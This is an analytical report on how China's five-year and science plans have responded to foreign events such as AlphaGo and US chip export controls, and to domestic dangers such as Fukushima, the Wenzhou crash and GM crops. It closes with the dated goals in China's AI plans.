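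The 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade appears to have helped speed up growth in defence spending that had already started. The South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call* (2024) dates more than a decade of double-digit growth from that year, and quotes a researcher who gives the bombing a significant share of the credit. But CNA, an American defence research organisation, noted before the tenth plan began that the official budget had already been growing by about 12 to 13 percent a year. It guessed that the new plan might add a few percentage points, because of both NATO's war in Kosovo and worries about Taiwan.

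Cheung (2018), in *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise*, takes a stronger view. He sees a direct causal link between the threats Chinese leaders perceive and the effort they put into military technology, and doubts that the defence industry would have overcome its old habits without outside shocks. His most obvious example is nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, which China developed while it feared both the Soviet Union and the United States. But Cheung ranks sustained support from top leaders above the foreign threat, and says the defence industry carefully follows its development plans. An outside shock may therefore change a military plan, but officials then follow the new plan as carefully as they followed the old one.

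From the 1990s on, it's hard to separate the effects of foreign threats and growing wealth on China's military research. Tensions with the United States and Taiwan rose in the same years that China became much richer, so military research would probably have grown a good deal even without those tensions.

### The financial crisis of 2008

The megaprojects of the 2006–2020 science plan had barely started when the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. According to Naughton, spending on them was only 6 billion yuan that year because several were still being set up. As part of its large economic stimulus, the Chinese government then tried to get every project running by the end of 2009. It missed this deadline by a few months, but spending jumped to 33 billion yuan.

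Some of that jump would have happened anyway, since a project costs more once engineers begin work. But the government was openly hurrying, and spending levelled off at about 45 to 50 billion yuan a year after the emergency passed, rather than falling back. The crisis most likely brought forward spending that officials already intended, and perhaps raised the total.

The emerging-industries programme owed more to the crisis. In the autumn of 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao held brainstorming sessions with 47 scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. He came to argue that technological breakthroughs had followed every great crisis in history, and that the countries that mastered them had emerged strongest. He said China had missed four such chances since the 1700s, and noted that rich countries were increasing their support for new industries. Wen announced the programme in November, and the State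 Council formally approved it in October 2010, a week before the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the twelfth five-year plan.

In between, officials changed the programme for reasons that had little to do with the crisis. A group from 20 ministries, led by the National Development and Reform Commission, added high-end machinery to the list, although much of that industry was hardly new. They also replaced "electric vehicles" with "new-energy vehicles", a safer category that included hybrids. The crisis gave the ministries an opportunity to create a programme, which they filled with industries they wanted to support.

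After the crisis, most rich countries wound down their emergency help for industry, but China did not. According to Naughton, Chinese leaders had noticed that market economies intervened when they were in trouble, and concluded that China should intervene permanently. Between January 2011 and June 2014, central government bodies issued 439 policies to carry out the emerging-industries programme. Foreign examples had helped China start both this programme and the 863 programme, and China continued both after the foreign efforts ended.

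### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the AI plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. That October the White House published a report on the future of AI and a strategy for federal research. China's State Council issued a national AI plan in July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Many writers have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

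AI was already gaining prominence in Chinese plans before AlphaGo's win in March 2016. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, publicly proposed a national AI project. That July the State Council included AI among the eleven fields of Internet Plus, its programme for spreading internet technology through the economy. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's win, four government agencies published a three-year AI programme, which they could hardly have written from scratch in that time.

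The 2030 megaprojects are a clearer test because the government published a list and then changed it. In its science plan for 2016–2020, issued in the summer of 2016, the State Council named AI as one of several fields "progressing by leaps and bounds". The plan listed 15 new megaprojects, including quantum communication and computing, brain research, aircraft engines, big data, and robots. None was for AI as such, although AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at Go several months earlier. Officials added AI as a sixteenth project in early 2017.

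The addition came about four months after the American reports, which makes them look like a more likely trigger than the match. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering had been studying what it called "AI 2.0" since around the end of 2015, and a proposal of that size takes time to pass through the ministries, so the dates also fit a domestic origin. Much of the work was already on the original list under brain research, big data and robots, so the addition partly gave existing work a higher rank and a new label.

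The 2017 plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that the major developed countries had issued strategies for it, but it doesn't name AlphaGo. Foreign events most plausibly affected which level of government issued the plan, since AI went within a year from being an item in other plans to having a national plan of its own.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI. The premier announced AI Plus in March 2024, but the State Council published the full programme only in August 2025. The government never reissued the 2017 plan or changed its target years. Baidu presented its own chatbot in March 2023, before the Politburo's statement, which supports the view that planners often follow firms.

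### American export controls

Unlike a foreign advance, which gives Chinese planners something to copy or fear, an export control deprives Chinese companies of technology they were using. In April 2018 the United States banned its companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which soon had to stop most of its business. Restrictions on Huawei followed in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips.

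Chinese planners had worried about such dependence for years. The emerging-industries plan for 2016–2020 stated that some core technologies were "still subject to human constraints", a rather literal translation of a Chinese phrase that means being at the mercy of others (*National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). In 2014, well before the ZTE ban, the government had also set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024.

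The ban and the later restrictions made an existing Chinese goal more important. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2022) finds that the fourteenth five-year plan treats national security and economic development as equally important, after earlier plans had given security only a "cameo". The plan also makes technological self-reliance the "strategic support" for national development. The South China Morning Post's *China's hi-tech direction for the next five years* reports that an early summary of the plan added AI, quantum communication and chips to a list of technologies that deserved state research. In the finished outline, China blames protectionism and unilateralism in general terms rather than any particular American rule.

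In September 2022, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that approved a "new whole-nation system" for core technologies, under which the state would gather institutes, universities and companies around chosen problems. The export controls that followed in October did not prompt this decision, but the earlier restrictions on ZTE and Huawei may have.

Feigenbaum (2017), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Chinese leaders have treated technology as a matter of national power since at least the Korean War of 1950–1953, so Xi's programmes have "strong antecedents" in old strategies. This may be why restrictions have only pushed China towards self-reliance. Its leaders might have looked for a compromise if they had regarded foreign chips as an ordinary purchase, but they already feared dependence and took the restrictions as proof that they had been right.

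Export controls can also make a chip target more important to Beijing and harder to reach on time. They give the government a reason to spend more on chipmaking and Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would once have rejected, but they also keep Chinese factories from getting the best machines. The Party's recommendations for the fifteenth plan, published in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and several other fields, but set no year for any particular chip.

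### Plans that outsiders can no longer read

American pressure probably also made Chinese planners less open. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative repeatedly cited Made in China 2025 in the report that justified new tariffs. Chinese officials and state media soon mentioned the programme much less often, and in March 2019 the premier left it out of his annual report to the legislature for the first time since 2015. The work continued under other names, and outside assessors could still score the programme's targets in 2025, so its absence from official speeches did not mean that China had dropped it.

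The 2021–2035 science plan has been harder to follow from the start. Chinese officials have referred to it in public, but the government had still not released the full text years after the period began. The 2021–2025 science plan also seems to have stayed largely out of view, although the 2016–2020 plan was published. Foreign pressure is the obvious explanation, and the timing fits, but disputes among ministries and the 2023 reorganisation of the science ministry may also be reasons.

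The 2006–2020 science plan was already partly secret, as the State Council never published the detailed version. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Shenguang, a laser-fusion project thought to be among the plan's unannounced megaprojects, aimed to achieve ignition by 2020. China has not announced ignition, and outsiders can't tell whether the project failed, ran late or was given a new deadline.

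China's record is harder to check without published plans. If officials keep deadlines private and announce only what they achieve, outsiders can't see the misses, and the planning system looks more reliable than it is. Outsiders may also assume that a programme is in trouble because nobody mentions it any more, when it is running as planned.

### Foreign advances that changed little

The cases in the table come mostly from histories of how China reacted, so they can't show how often it reacts. The United States produces several striking advances or policies in a typical year, and China issues many plans. Almost any Chinese plan will therefore follow some American event within 16 months, and its drafters may well cite that event to win support for something they already wanted.

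Several important foreign advances had little visible effect on China's plans. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. The win was much like AlphaGo's, but no national AI plan followed, and within a year Zhu Rongji was cutting back the state's flagship technology projects. In June 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT's technology developed from. China's fourteenth plan, released nine months later, listed AI among its priorities but included no special programme for large language models.

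China sometimes acted so long after a foreign announcement that it may not have been reacting to it. The United States announced a large brain-research initiative in April 2013. China put brain research in its five-year plan in 2016 but did not start funding its own national project on a large scale until 2021.

The 1991 Gulf War is the most informative of these cases because it shocked Chinese leaders but did little by itself to raise military spending. Yue Gang, a retired Chinese colonel, told the South China Morning Post that American high-tech weapons had shocked them into trying to modernise the armed forces. Yet in 1997 military spending fell to a record low of 1.03 percent of GDP because the government was short of money. The newspaper also noted that a quarter of a century after American B-2 bombers impressed Chinese officers over Yugoslavia, China was still developing its first home-made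 bomber with intercontinental range.

Other priorities last for decades without a shock. ChinaTalk's *China's technology long game* traces China's clean-energy drive to the sixth plan (1981–1985) and attributes it to long-standing worries about energy security. Domestic events have also done more than foreign ones to make plans fail, as shown by the four plans Naughton counts as abandoned.

When events did change plans, Chinese officials or scientists already had a proposal and the government could find the money. Zhao's groups had been at work for more than two years before the 863 letter, the military was already investing in missiles before the embassy bombing, and the megaprojects were waiting for funds when the financial crisis came. After the Gulf War, the officers had ideas but lacked money. These two conditions fit the cases well, but they are easy to find in hindsight because almost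 every successful programme had some earlier supporter. A fair test would list the foreign advances that people considered important at the time and check whether Chinese plans changed in the three years after each one.

When a change in China follows a foreign event, domestic causes are still worth checking. China has greatly accelerated its nuclear build-up since 2019, during its worst relations with the United States in decades. Cunningham attributes the acceleration mainly to a change inside China in who influences nuclear strategy, rather than to foreign pressure.

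## Whether plans slow down when a danger appears

Foreign shocks have usually led China to speed up its programmes, but the disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant slowed its nuclear programme. Three reactors at the plant melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. China was then building more reactors than any other country and intended to build even faster. Within a week, its government had stopped approving new ones.

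### Nuclear power after Fukushima

How far the accident set China back depends on which 2020 target one measures from. The published target, set in a special plan in 2007, was 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor). According to *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, from the American environmental group NRDC, China was on course to reach 40 gigawatts by 2015, so officials had begun to discuss much higher figures. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, an industry reference page, puts the later projections at 70 to 80 gigawatts, and Liu (2011), in *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants*, gave 86. The National Development and Reform Commission had meant to update the 2007 plan after the legislature's session in March 2011, but the accident happened first.

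Some officials already wanted to slow down. In January 2011 the State Council's research office advised limiting operating nuclear capacity in 2020 to 70 gigawatts, because faster growth would strain quality control among suppliers. It also warned that the nuclear safety regulator had only 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020.

On 16 March, five days after the earthquake, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting that ordered safety checks at every nuclear facility and suspended approvals until the government had a new safety plan. The State Council also held back four approved reactors due to start that year. But work continued on the 25 reactors under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants*.

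Inspectors concluded that most plants met Chinese rules and international standards, but that some needed better flood protection and some had no guidelines for managing a severe accident. They listed 16 areas to improve within three years. In February 2012 the State Council reviewed the inspection report and the draft safety plan and sent both back for more work. Zhou (2012), in *China responds to Fukushima*, describes this as a surprise, since the council rarely rejects papers that get that far. The council approved both on 31 May.

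The suspension formally ended on 24 October 2012, after 19 months. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reports that Wen promised only a "small number" of approvals a year, whereas builders had started nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010. New reactors had to use third-generation designs, which have better safety systems but were largely untried, and until 2015 companies could build them only on the coast. The government also set a new 2020 target of 58 gigawatts in operation and another 30 under construction. But it approved no new reactors until 2015, according to South China Morning Post's *China's cabinet approves two new nuclear power plants*, so in practice the pause lasted about four years.

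Zheng (2021) reported in *Nation's nuclear energy on steady development track, say experts* that China ended 2020 with about 51 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in operation and a little over 20 under construction. The table compares this result with China's other nuclear targets and official projections, the two oldest of which come from *Riding to the Rescue?*, a sceptical study of Chinese nuclear power.

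| Year set | Target or projection | Capacity reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 gigawatts by 2000 | 2.2 |
| 1996 | 20 gigawatts by 2010 | 10.3 |
| 2007 | 40 gigawatts by 2020 | About 51 |
| 2012 | 58 gigawatts by 2020 | About 51 |
| 2021 | 70 gigawatts by 2025 | About 62 |
| 2026 | 110 gigawatts by 2030 | Due in 2030 |

The only target in the table that China has met is the one in its 2007 plan, published four years before the Fukushima accident. China beat it by 11 gigawatts despite the pause. The 2012 figure was lower than officials had been hoping for but higher than the one they had published. Someone who knew only the 2007 plan and the 2020 result might conclude that Fukushima had made no difference.

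### How much of the delay was about safety

If 80 gigawatts is a fair measure of what officials expected in early 2011, China ended 2020 about 29 gigawatts short. The research office had recommended cutting ten of those before the accident. The 2012 plan cut another 12, and the accident is the obvious reason. China missed the revised target by the remaining seven. This division is rough because China had also missed its goals for 2000 and 2010 by about half or more without any accident, so some of the 80 gigawatts would probably never have been built on time.

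Cost and weak demand became more important later. From 2016 to 2018 the government again approved no reactors. MIT Technology Review reported that growth in electricity use had slowed from more than 10 percent a year in the early 2000s to less than 4 percent, and that power from new wind and solar plants was about 20 percent cheaper than power from new nuclear plants. Power Magazine's *China's Nuclear Expansion Mired in Overcapacity* reported in 2017 that China had more power stations than it needed and would probably still have too many until at least 2020. Carnegie Endowment's *What is China's Nuclear New Normal?* (2018) adds that the state nuclear companies had borrowed up to or beyond their official debt limits and faced competition from the coal industry.

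The second gap in approvals, from 2016 to 2018, came too late to affect the 2020 result. François Morin, the World Nuclear Association's China director, told Taipei Times (2026) that Chinese reactors take five to seven years to build. A reactor approved in 2016 would therefore not have been running before 2021. The gap helps explain why China missed its 2025 target, but the 2020 shortfall stems from decisions made by 2015.

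Those earlier decisions involved both safety and cost. Because the 2012 safety rules allowed only third-generation designs, the programme came to depend on a few new models, including the American AP1000. The first AP1000, at Sanmen on the east coast, ran five years late. It was working by 2020, so the delay did not directly lower that year's total, but Dialogue Earth reported that China would be reluctant to order more until the first ones had proved reliable. The extra safety features also made new reactors more expensive. It isn't possible to say exactly how much of the delay was due to safety and how much to these commercial problems.

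The ban on inland plants is better evidence that safety concerns had an effect of their own. Construction had been due to start around 2011 at three inland sites, each meant to have four AP1000 reactors. The nuclear industry had counted on inland projects for as much as three-quarters of its future investment. After Fukushima, officials worried that these plants would pollute the rivers they used and would be hard to cool during droughts. The thirteenth five-year plan (2016–2020) still called for preparatory work inland, but the State Council has not approved the projects. Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026) reported that the eight additional reactors approved on 31 July 2026 were all in coastal provinces. Weak demand can't explain the ban any more, because the State Council has approved ten or more reactors a year since 2022.

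The pause also changed what Chinese engineers worked on. Construction slowed, but research on the next generation of reactors sped up. Before the accident, companies planned to build more than 50 further CPR-1000 reactors, a second-generation design based on French technology, but the government approved no more of them afterwards. All three of the big nuclear companies announced their own third-generation designs, and in February 2012 the energy administration started 13 research projects on reactor safety. Two of the companies later combined their designs as the Hualong One, which first produced power commercially in 2021. *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts seven Hualong One reactors operating in China, 16 under construction and 18 more approved.

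China kept its long-term goal and now wants 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, which would probably put it ahead of the United States. CSIS points out that China has missed the nuclear targets in its last three five-year plans, and Morin expects it to reach this one a few years late.

### High-speed rail after Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011 lightning stopped a bullet train on a viaduct near the eastern city of Wenzhou, and another train ran into it. The crash killed 40 people and injured nearly 200. Investigators blamed faulty signalling equipment, and many Chinese people accused the government of putting speed and prestige ahead of safety.

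The State Council responded on 10 August, 18 days later, at another meeting chaired by Wen. It temporarily stopped considering new railway projects and ordered checks on all high-speed lines in service or under construction. Associated Press (2011) reported that factories also halted production of some bullet trains. Trains designed for 350 kilometres an hour would now run at 300, and newly opened lines would start at lower speeds than planned.

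The crash was only partly responsible for the slower trains. In February the government had dismissed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, who was under investigation for corruption and had once boasted that trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line could reach 380 kilometres an hour. His successor, Sheng Guangzu, had argued for lower speeds ever since. According to an analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment in August 2011, Sheng announced a cut from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour in April, three months before the crash, largely because people feared that corrupt contractors had built unsafe lines. When the Beijing–Shanghai line opened in June, its trains already ran at the lower speed. The crash may have made it easier for Sheng to defend the slowdown to people in the industry, who worried that it would make trains less competitive.

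The freeze on approvals is easier to attribute to the crash, but it did no lasting damage to the programme. In 2011 China planned to have 10,000 miles (about 16,000 kilometres) of high-speed railway by 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China to slow its high-speed trains*. By the end of 2020 it had about 38,000 kilometres. Speeds stayed lower for several years, and trains between Beijing and Shanghai began regular service at 350 kilometres an hour only in September 2017, six years after the line opened.

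### Genetically modified crops

The 2006–2020 science plan included a megaproject for genetically modified (GM) crops, and by 2013 the government had spent billions of yuan on research. In August 2009 the agriculture ministry gave safety certificates to two kinds of insect-resistant rice and to a maize that makes animal feed more nutritious. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, expected farmers to grow them commercially within two or three years, once the seeds had passed the ordinary field trials for new varieties. No accident prompted the delay that followed.

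Opposition grew quickly. *Chinese Green Light for GM Rice and Maize Prompts Outcry* (Jia, 2010) describes a protest by more than a hundred intellectuals and prominent officials. Supporters thought the protest would not cause any delay. In March 2013, Peng Yufa, a member of the ministry's safety committee, told reporters that the government had not given the public enough information about GM crops and that they were still under debate. Manitoba Co-operator's *China delays GMO corn, rice to woo the public* (2013) reports that government scientists confirmed the delay was an attempt to head off public fears. The rice certificates expired on 17 August 2014 without a commercial harvest.

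The delay applied to staple foods rather than to GM technology as a whole. Chinese farmers had planted 3.8 million hectares of GM crops in 2007, nearly all of it cotton, and they kept growing GM cotton. Research also continued. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese GMO Research Outpaces Approvals* (2014) described a new mildew-resistant strain of wheat developed by Chinese scientists, at a time when the government was approving no new GM food crops for planting.

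The agriculture ministry licensed the first companies to produce and sell GM maize and soybean seed only in December 2023, about 14 years after the first certificates, and the varieties were different from those first certified. GM rice was still not on the market. Apart from the inland reactors, this is the longest delay of the three cases. Officials never announced a pause, but they didn't take the next step.

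### What the delays have in common

| Programme | Who held it back | When | Length of delay | Long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal reactors | State Council | 5 days after the Fukushima earthquake | 19 months officially, about four years in practice | Kept, later raised |
| Inland reactors | State Council | 19 months after the earthquake | About 15 years so far | Kept in the plan for 2016–2020, but without approvals |
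| Trains at 350 km/h | Railway ministry, then State Council | First cut three months before the Wenzhou crash, another 18 days after it | About six years | Kept; network target exceeded |
| GM maize | Agriculture ministry | Gradually, after protests in 2010 | About 14 years | Kept |

The reactor and train cases show that the momentum of existing plans does little to stop the State Council when it wants to act quickly. Nuclear companies and provinces had strong reasons to object to the suspension but could not prevent it. Before the accident, energy officials had talked of as many as 40 nuclear projects in 2011–2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied to host plants, according to Lan (2012), in *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*. The companies and provinces may have had more influence over the State Council's decision to let reactors under construction continue,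 since those projects already had the most money, jobs and contracts attached.

Warnings from experts had less effect than accidents. The State Council's research office raised concerns about nuclear quality control and staffing two months before Fukushima, but approvals stopped only after the meltdowns. On the railways, a warning led to lower speeds, but it coincided with a corruption scandal and the arrival of a new minister, and the government froze new lines only after a fatal accident.

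Even a danger outside China, or one that was not well established, could have this effect. Fukushima harmed nobody in China, yet the government reacted faster to it than to Wenzhou. People feared that GM food might be harmful, though the government's own safety reviewers had not found any harm. In all three cases, ordinary people could easily imagine being harmed and would know whom to blame. The Carnegie Endowment's 2018 analysis argues that Chinese leaders saw at once in 2011 that their public would blame the Party and the state for a nuclear accident, whereas the Japanese public could blame an unpopular electricity company.

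Waiting also caused relatively little disruption. When the nuclear suspension ended, nuclear plants supplied 1.8 percent of China's electricity and coal about 80 percent, so a few years' delay did not threaten the power supply. Slower trains still carried passengers, and farmers could still plant ordinary rice. The government might have been less patient if the delayed technology had been essential to the economy or the armed forces. It would be unlikely, for instance, to pause its nuclear weapons programme because of public distrust.

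We also can't tell from these cases how China would respond if a rival held back. China Daily noted that Japan, Germany and Switzerland also suspended nuclear projects after Fukushima, but they were reacting to the same accident, and China was not racing them to build reactors. China held back on GM food crops while other countries went ahead, which suggests that it can tolerate falling behind in a field where its public is afraid. None of the three programmes involved a strategic technology in which a competitor had voluntarily slowed down, as Western developers would in an AI slowdown. In that situation, Chinese leaders would have to weigh the danger against the chance to take the lead, which they did not have to do after Fukushima or Wenzhou, or with GM rice.

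## What the plans fix for AI and what they leave open

When China paused its reactors and slowed its trains, outsiders could measure the delay against published targets. A delay in AI would be much harder to measure. The AI plans set many dates, but most are for how widely people use AI or how large the industry becomes, and several others are for how China ranks against other countries. The government has published no timetable for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

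### The dated goals

Most of the dates come from three documents. The first is the national AI plan of July 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)* (2017). The second, from August 2025, sets out AI Plus, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy, government and daily life (State Council, 2025). The third is the outline of the fifteenth five-year plan, from March 2026.

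| Year | Goal | Document | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | 2017 AI plan | China's rank |
| 2020 | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan, related industries above 1 trillion | 2017 AI plan | Industry size |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | 2017 AI plan | China's rank |
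| 2025 | Core industry above 400 billion yuan, related industries above 5 trillion | 2017 AI plan | Industry size |
| 2027 | AI closely integrated with six fields; smart devices and AI agents above 70% | AI Plus | Adoption |
| 2030 | World-leading theories, technologies and applications; the world's main centre of AI innovation | 2017 AI plan | China's rank |
| 2030 | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan, related industries above 10 trillion | 2017 AI plan | Industry size |
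| 2030 | Smart devices and AI agents above 90% | AI Plus | Adoption |
| 2030 | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP | Fifteenth plan | Industry size |
| 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society | AI Plus | Adoption |

In the 2017 plan the State Council also wanted some ethical norms by 2020, the first AI laws and safety assessments by 2025, and a fuller set of rules by 2030.

The 12.5 percent figure is only loosely an AI goal. *Beijing puts AI, tech investments first in five-year plan* (Chu, Chen and Baptista, 2026) reports it alongside the plan's AI policies, but it covers all the core digital industries, including communications technology and cloud computing. China could reach it with mediocre AI models if enough companies bought cloud services.

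The fifteenth plan covers the supply of chips, computing power, data and software at length but sets no dates for it. Press reports make the plan sound firmer than it is on computing clusters, the huge groups of linked chips that companies use to train models. CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs* says the government promises to build "hyper-scale" clusters, but in EUCLERA's translation, planners promise only "feasibility studies" for the largest ones. They set a figure of 500,000 for new advanced 5G base stations but none for AI computing capacity. They also give open-source AI general support. AI Plus is more inventive and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

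None of the three documents sets a date by which a Chinese model should be able to do a particular thing. The 2017 plan comes closest, calling for AI "with autonomous learning ability" to achieve breakthroughs in many areas by 2025, but that goal is too vague for anyone to say exactly when it has been met. The industry ministry was more specific in an action plan for 2018–2020. DigiChina's translation, *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, notes that the action plan contains some concrete metrics for measuring progress, but they only ran to 2020.

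The fifteenth plan has one short phrase about artificial general intelligence (AGI), "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, but Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the Chinese term suggests AI with general uses more than AI with a human-like mind. The premier's 2026 work report did not mention the subject, and she concludes that officials see it as a longer-term aim. The outline's priorities for brain research also include building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Neither passage sets a target year.

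### What the 70 and 90 percent figures count

The adoption goals are the most precise numbers in AI Plus, and people often misread them. In the English translation published by CSET, the goal for 2027 is that the "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents will exceed 70%". For 2030, the translation uses "adoption rate" and the figure rises to 90 percent. The two English terms translate the same word, *pujilü*, in the State Council's Chinese text. The Chinese also has a word meaning "and so on" after "intelligent agents", which the translation omits, so the figures cover other applications too.

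The State Council's examples of smart terminals are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. An agent is software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The figures therefore measure how widely these products have spread, and a country could reach 90 percent using models well behind the best.

The State Council doesn't specify what the 70 percent refers to. If it is the share of new phones and computers with AI features, manufacturers might reach it in a couple of product cycles, but the goal is far more demanding if it is the share of companies using agents. Officials will be able to choose the definition that suits them when the target year comes, much as they did when they recalculated the energy target.

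Some journalists have given the AI Plus figures their own meaning. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article in the science ministry's newspaper, describes AI applications reaching 70 percent adoption in six priority areas. The Ukrainian site IT News presents the figures as AI's penetration of the whole economy and attributes them to the fifteenth five-year plan, but they come from AI Plus, and the outline's section on the programme doesn't repeat them. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) keeps to the official wording.

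Local governments have copied the goal, and at least one has raised it. In December 2025 Chongqing's city government promised to pass 70 percent by 2026, a year before the country as a whole, and 80 percent by 2027. In 2006, by contrast, Shanghai and Guangdong bargained for easier energy targets, which were binding and which officials could measure. A city risks little by promising more than Beijing on the AI goal, because nobody has defined the percentage.

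The government presents these as goals for using AI. In Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025), Huo Fupeng, an official at the planning agency's innovation centre, calls the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to work. Ministries have since issued follow-up policies, including the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, in which the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies explain how factories should deploy large models and agents.

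### How the 2017 goals have fared

The goals for China's rank in 2020 and 2025 were easy to meet in some fields and hard in others. In the 2017 plan, the State Council described China as leading the world in voice and visual recognition, so by its own account China had already met the goal of being "in step with globally advanced levels" in those fields. The three years between GPT-3 and Baidu's chatbot suggest that the goal was hard to meet in language models.

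The State Council wanted "some technologies and applications" to lead the world by 2025. China can reasonably claim this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In March 2026 the planning agency made a much broader claim, reporting that China "now leads the world" in AI research and application, according to CNA. People building the models had been more pessimistic two months earlier. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be growing.

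China introduced its AI rules roughly on schedule. The fifteenth plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment systems, which implies that these already exist, though the 2025 AI Plus text still calls for advancing legislation.

Whether China met the industry-size goals depends mostly on what officials count. The plan's list of objectives doesn't define a "core" or a "related" industry, and it gives no starting figure. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017 from iiMedia Research, which made the 2020 goal a tenfold increase. The industry would have had to more than double every year for three years to reach that goal, while the later goals require growth of only about 20 percent a year. Planners are unlikely to have expected growth to slow so suddenly, so they were probably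 counting more companies than iiMedia did.

Local plans suggest that more activity is now counted as AI industry, that the 2017 plan's national goal for 2030 was modest, or both. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026–2030, sets a goal of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of its "intelligent economy" by 2030. That is a quarter of the national goal, though Chongqing has only a little over 2 percent of China's people.

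The target for AI-related industries hasn't changed in nine years. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie of the planning agency told reporters that these industries would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to UDN's *陸十五五規劃 訂 AI 高標 四年後產業規模要增至46兆元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The State Council chose the same number in 2017, before ChatGPT and the American chip restrictions. That the number stayed the same through both shocks is only weak evidence that plans hold China to its course, because it is loosely defined and officials can adjust what it includes.

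### What the state can speed up

Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, find that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. The 2017 plan reflected this by making "market-dominant" one of its four principles and letting companies choose their own technical approach. The fifteenth five-year plan gives leading companies more of this freedom, even in state-funded research.

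The government still has a lot of money to offer. China spent 3.92 trillion yuan on all research and development in 2025, Xinhua reports, but companies pay for most of it and decide how to use their share. The state's investment funds are a more direct tool. The Standard's *China's five-year roadmap bets big on innovation in strategic leap* describes a national venture fund that was set up in December 2025 to attract around a trillion yuan, and a planned mergers fund on a similar scale. Haidian, the Beijing district where many technology companies have their offices, pledged more than 9 billion yuan for industrial innovation in 2026. It was an early backer of Zhipu and the chip designer Moore Threads.

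Zhipu has also raised money from ordinary investors. In January 2026, it and MiniMax, another model developer, together raised over a billion dollars in Hong Kong. Zhipu is neither a state project nor purely private, and it's hard to tell which funding paid for which of its models.

Private money may also become scarcer. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's AI industry to lose money until 2030, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. More than 1,100 Chinese language models are competing, and their makers are cutting prices to win customers. If investors cut their funding, the companies that survive will depend more on state funds and bank loans, and officials will have more say over what they build.

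The state is better at distributing computing power than at creating more of it. China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). An exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second. That capacity is split among many separate data centres, some of which local governments built to meet digital targets without checking whether anyone needed them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that this is why the fifteenth plan concentrates on pooling computing power and moving organisations to large cloud providers. She notes that about 28 percent of Chinese computing uses the cloud, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Better chips are now an engineering problem, and she thinks the state can do little more to bring them sooner.

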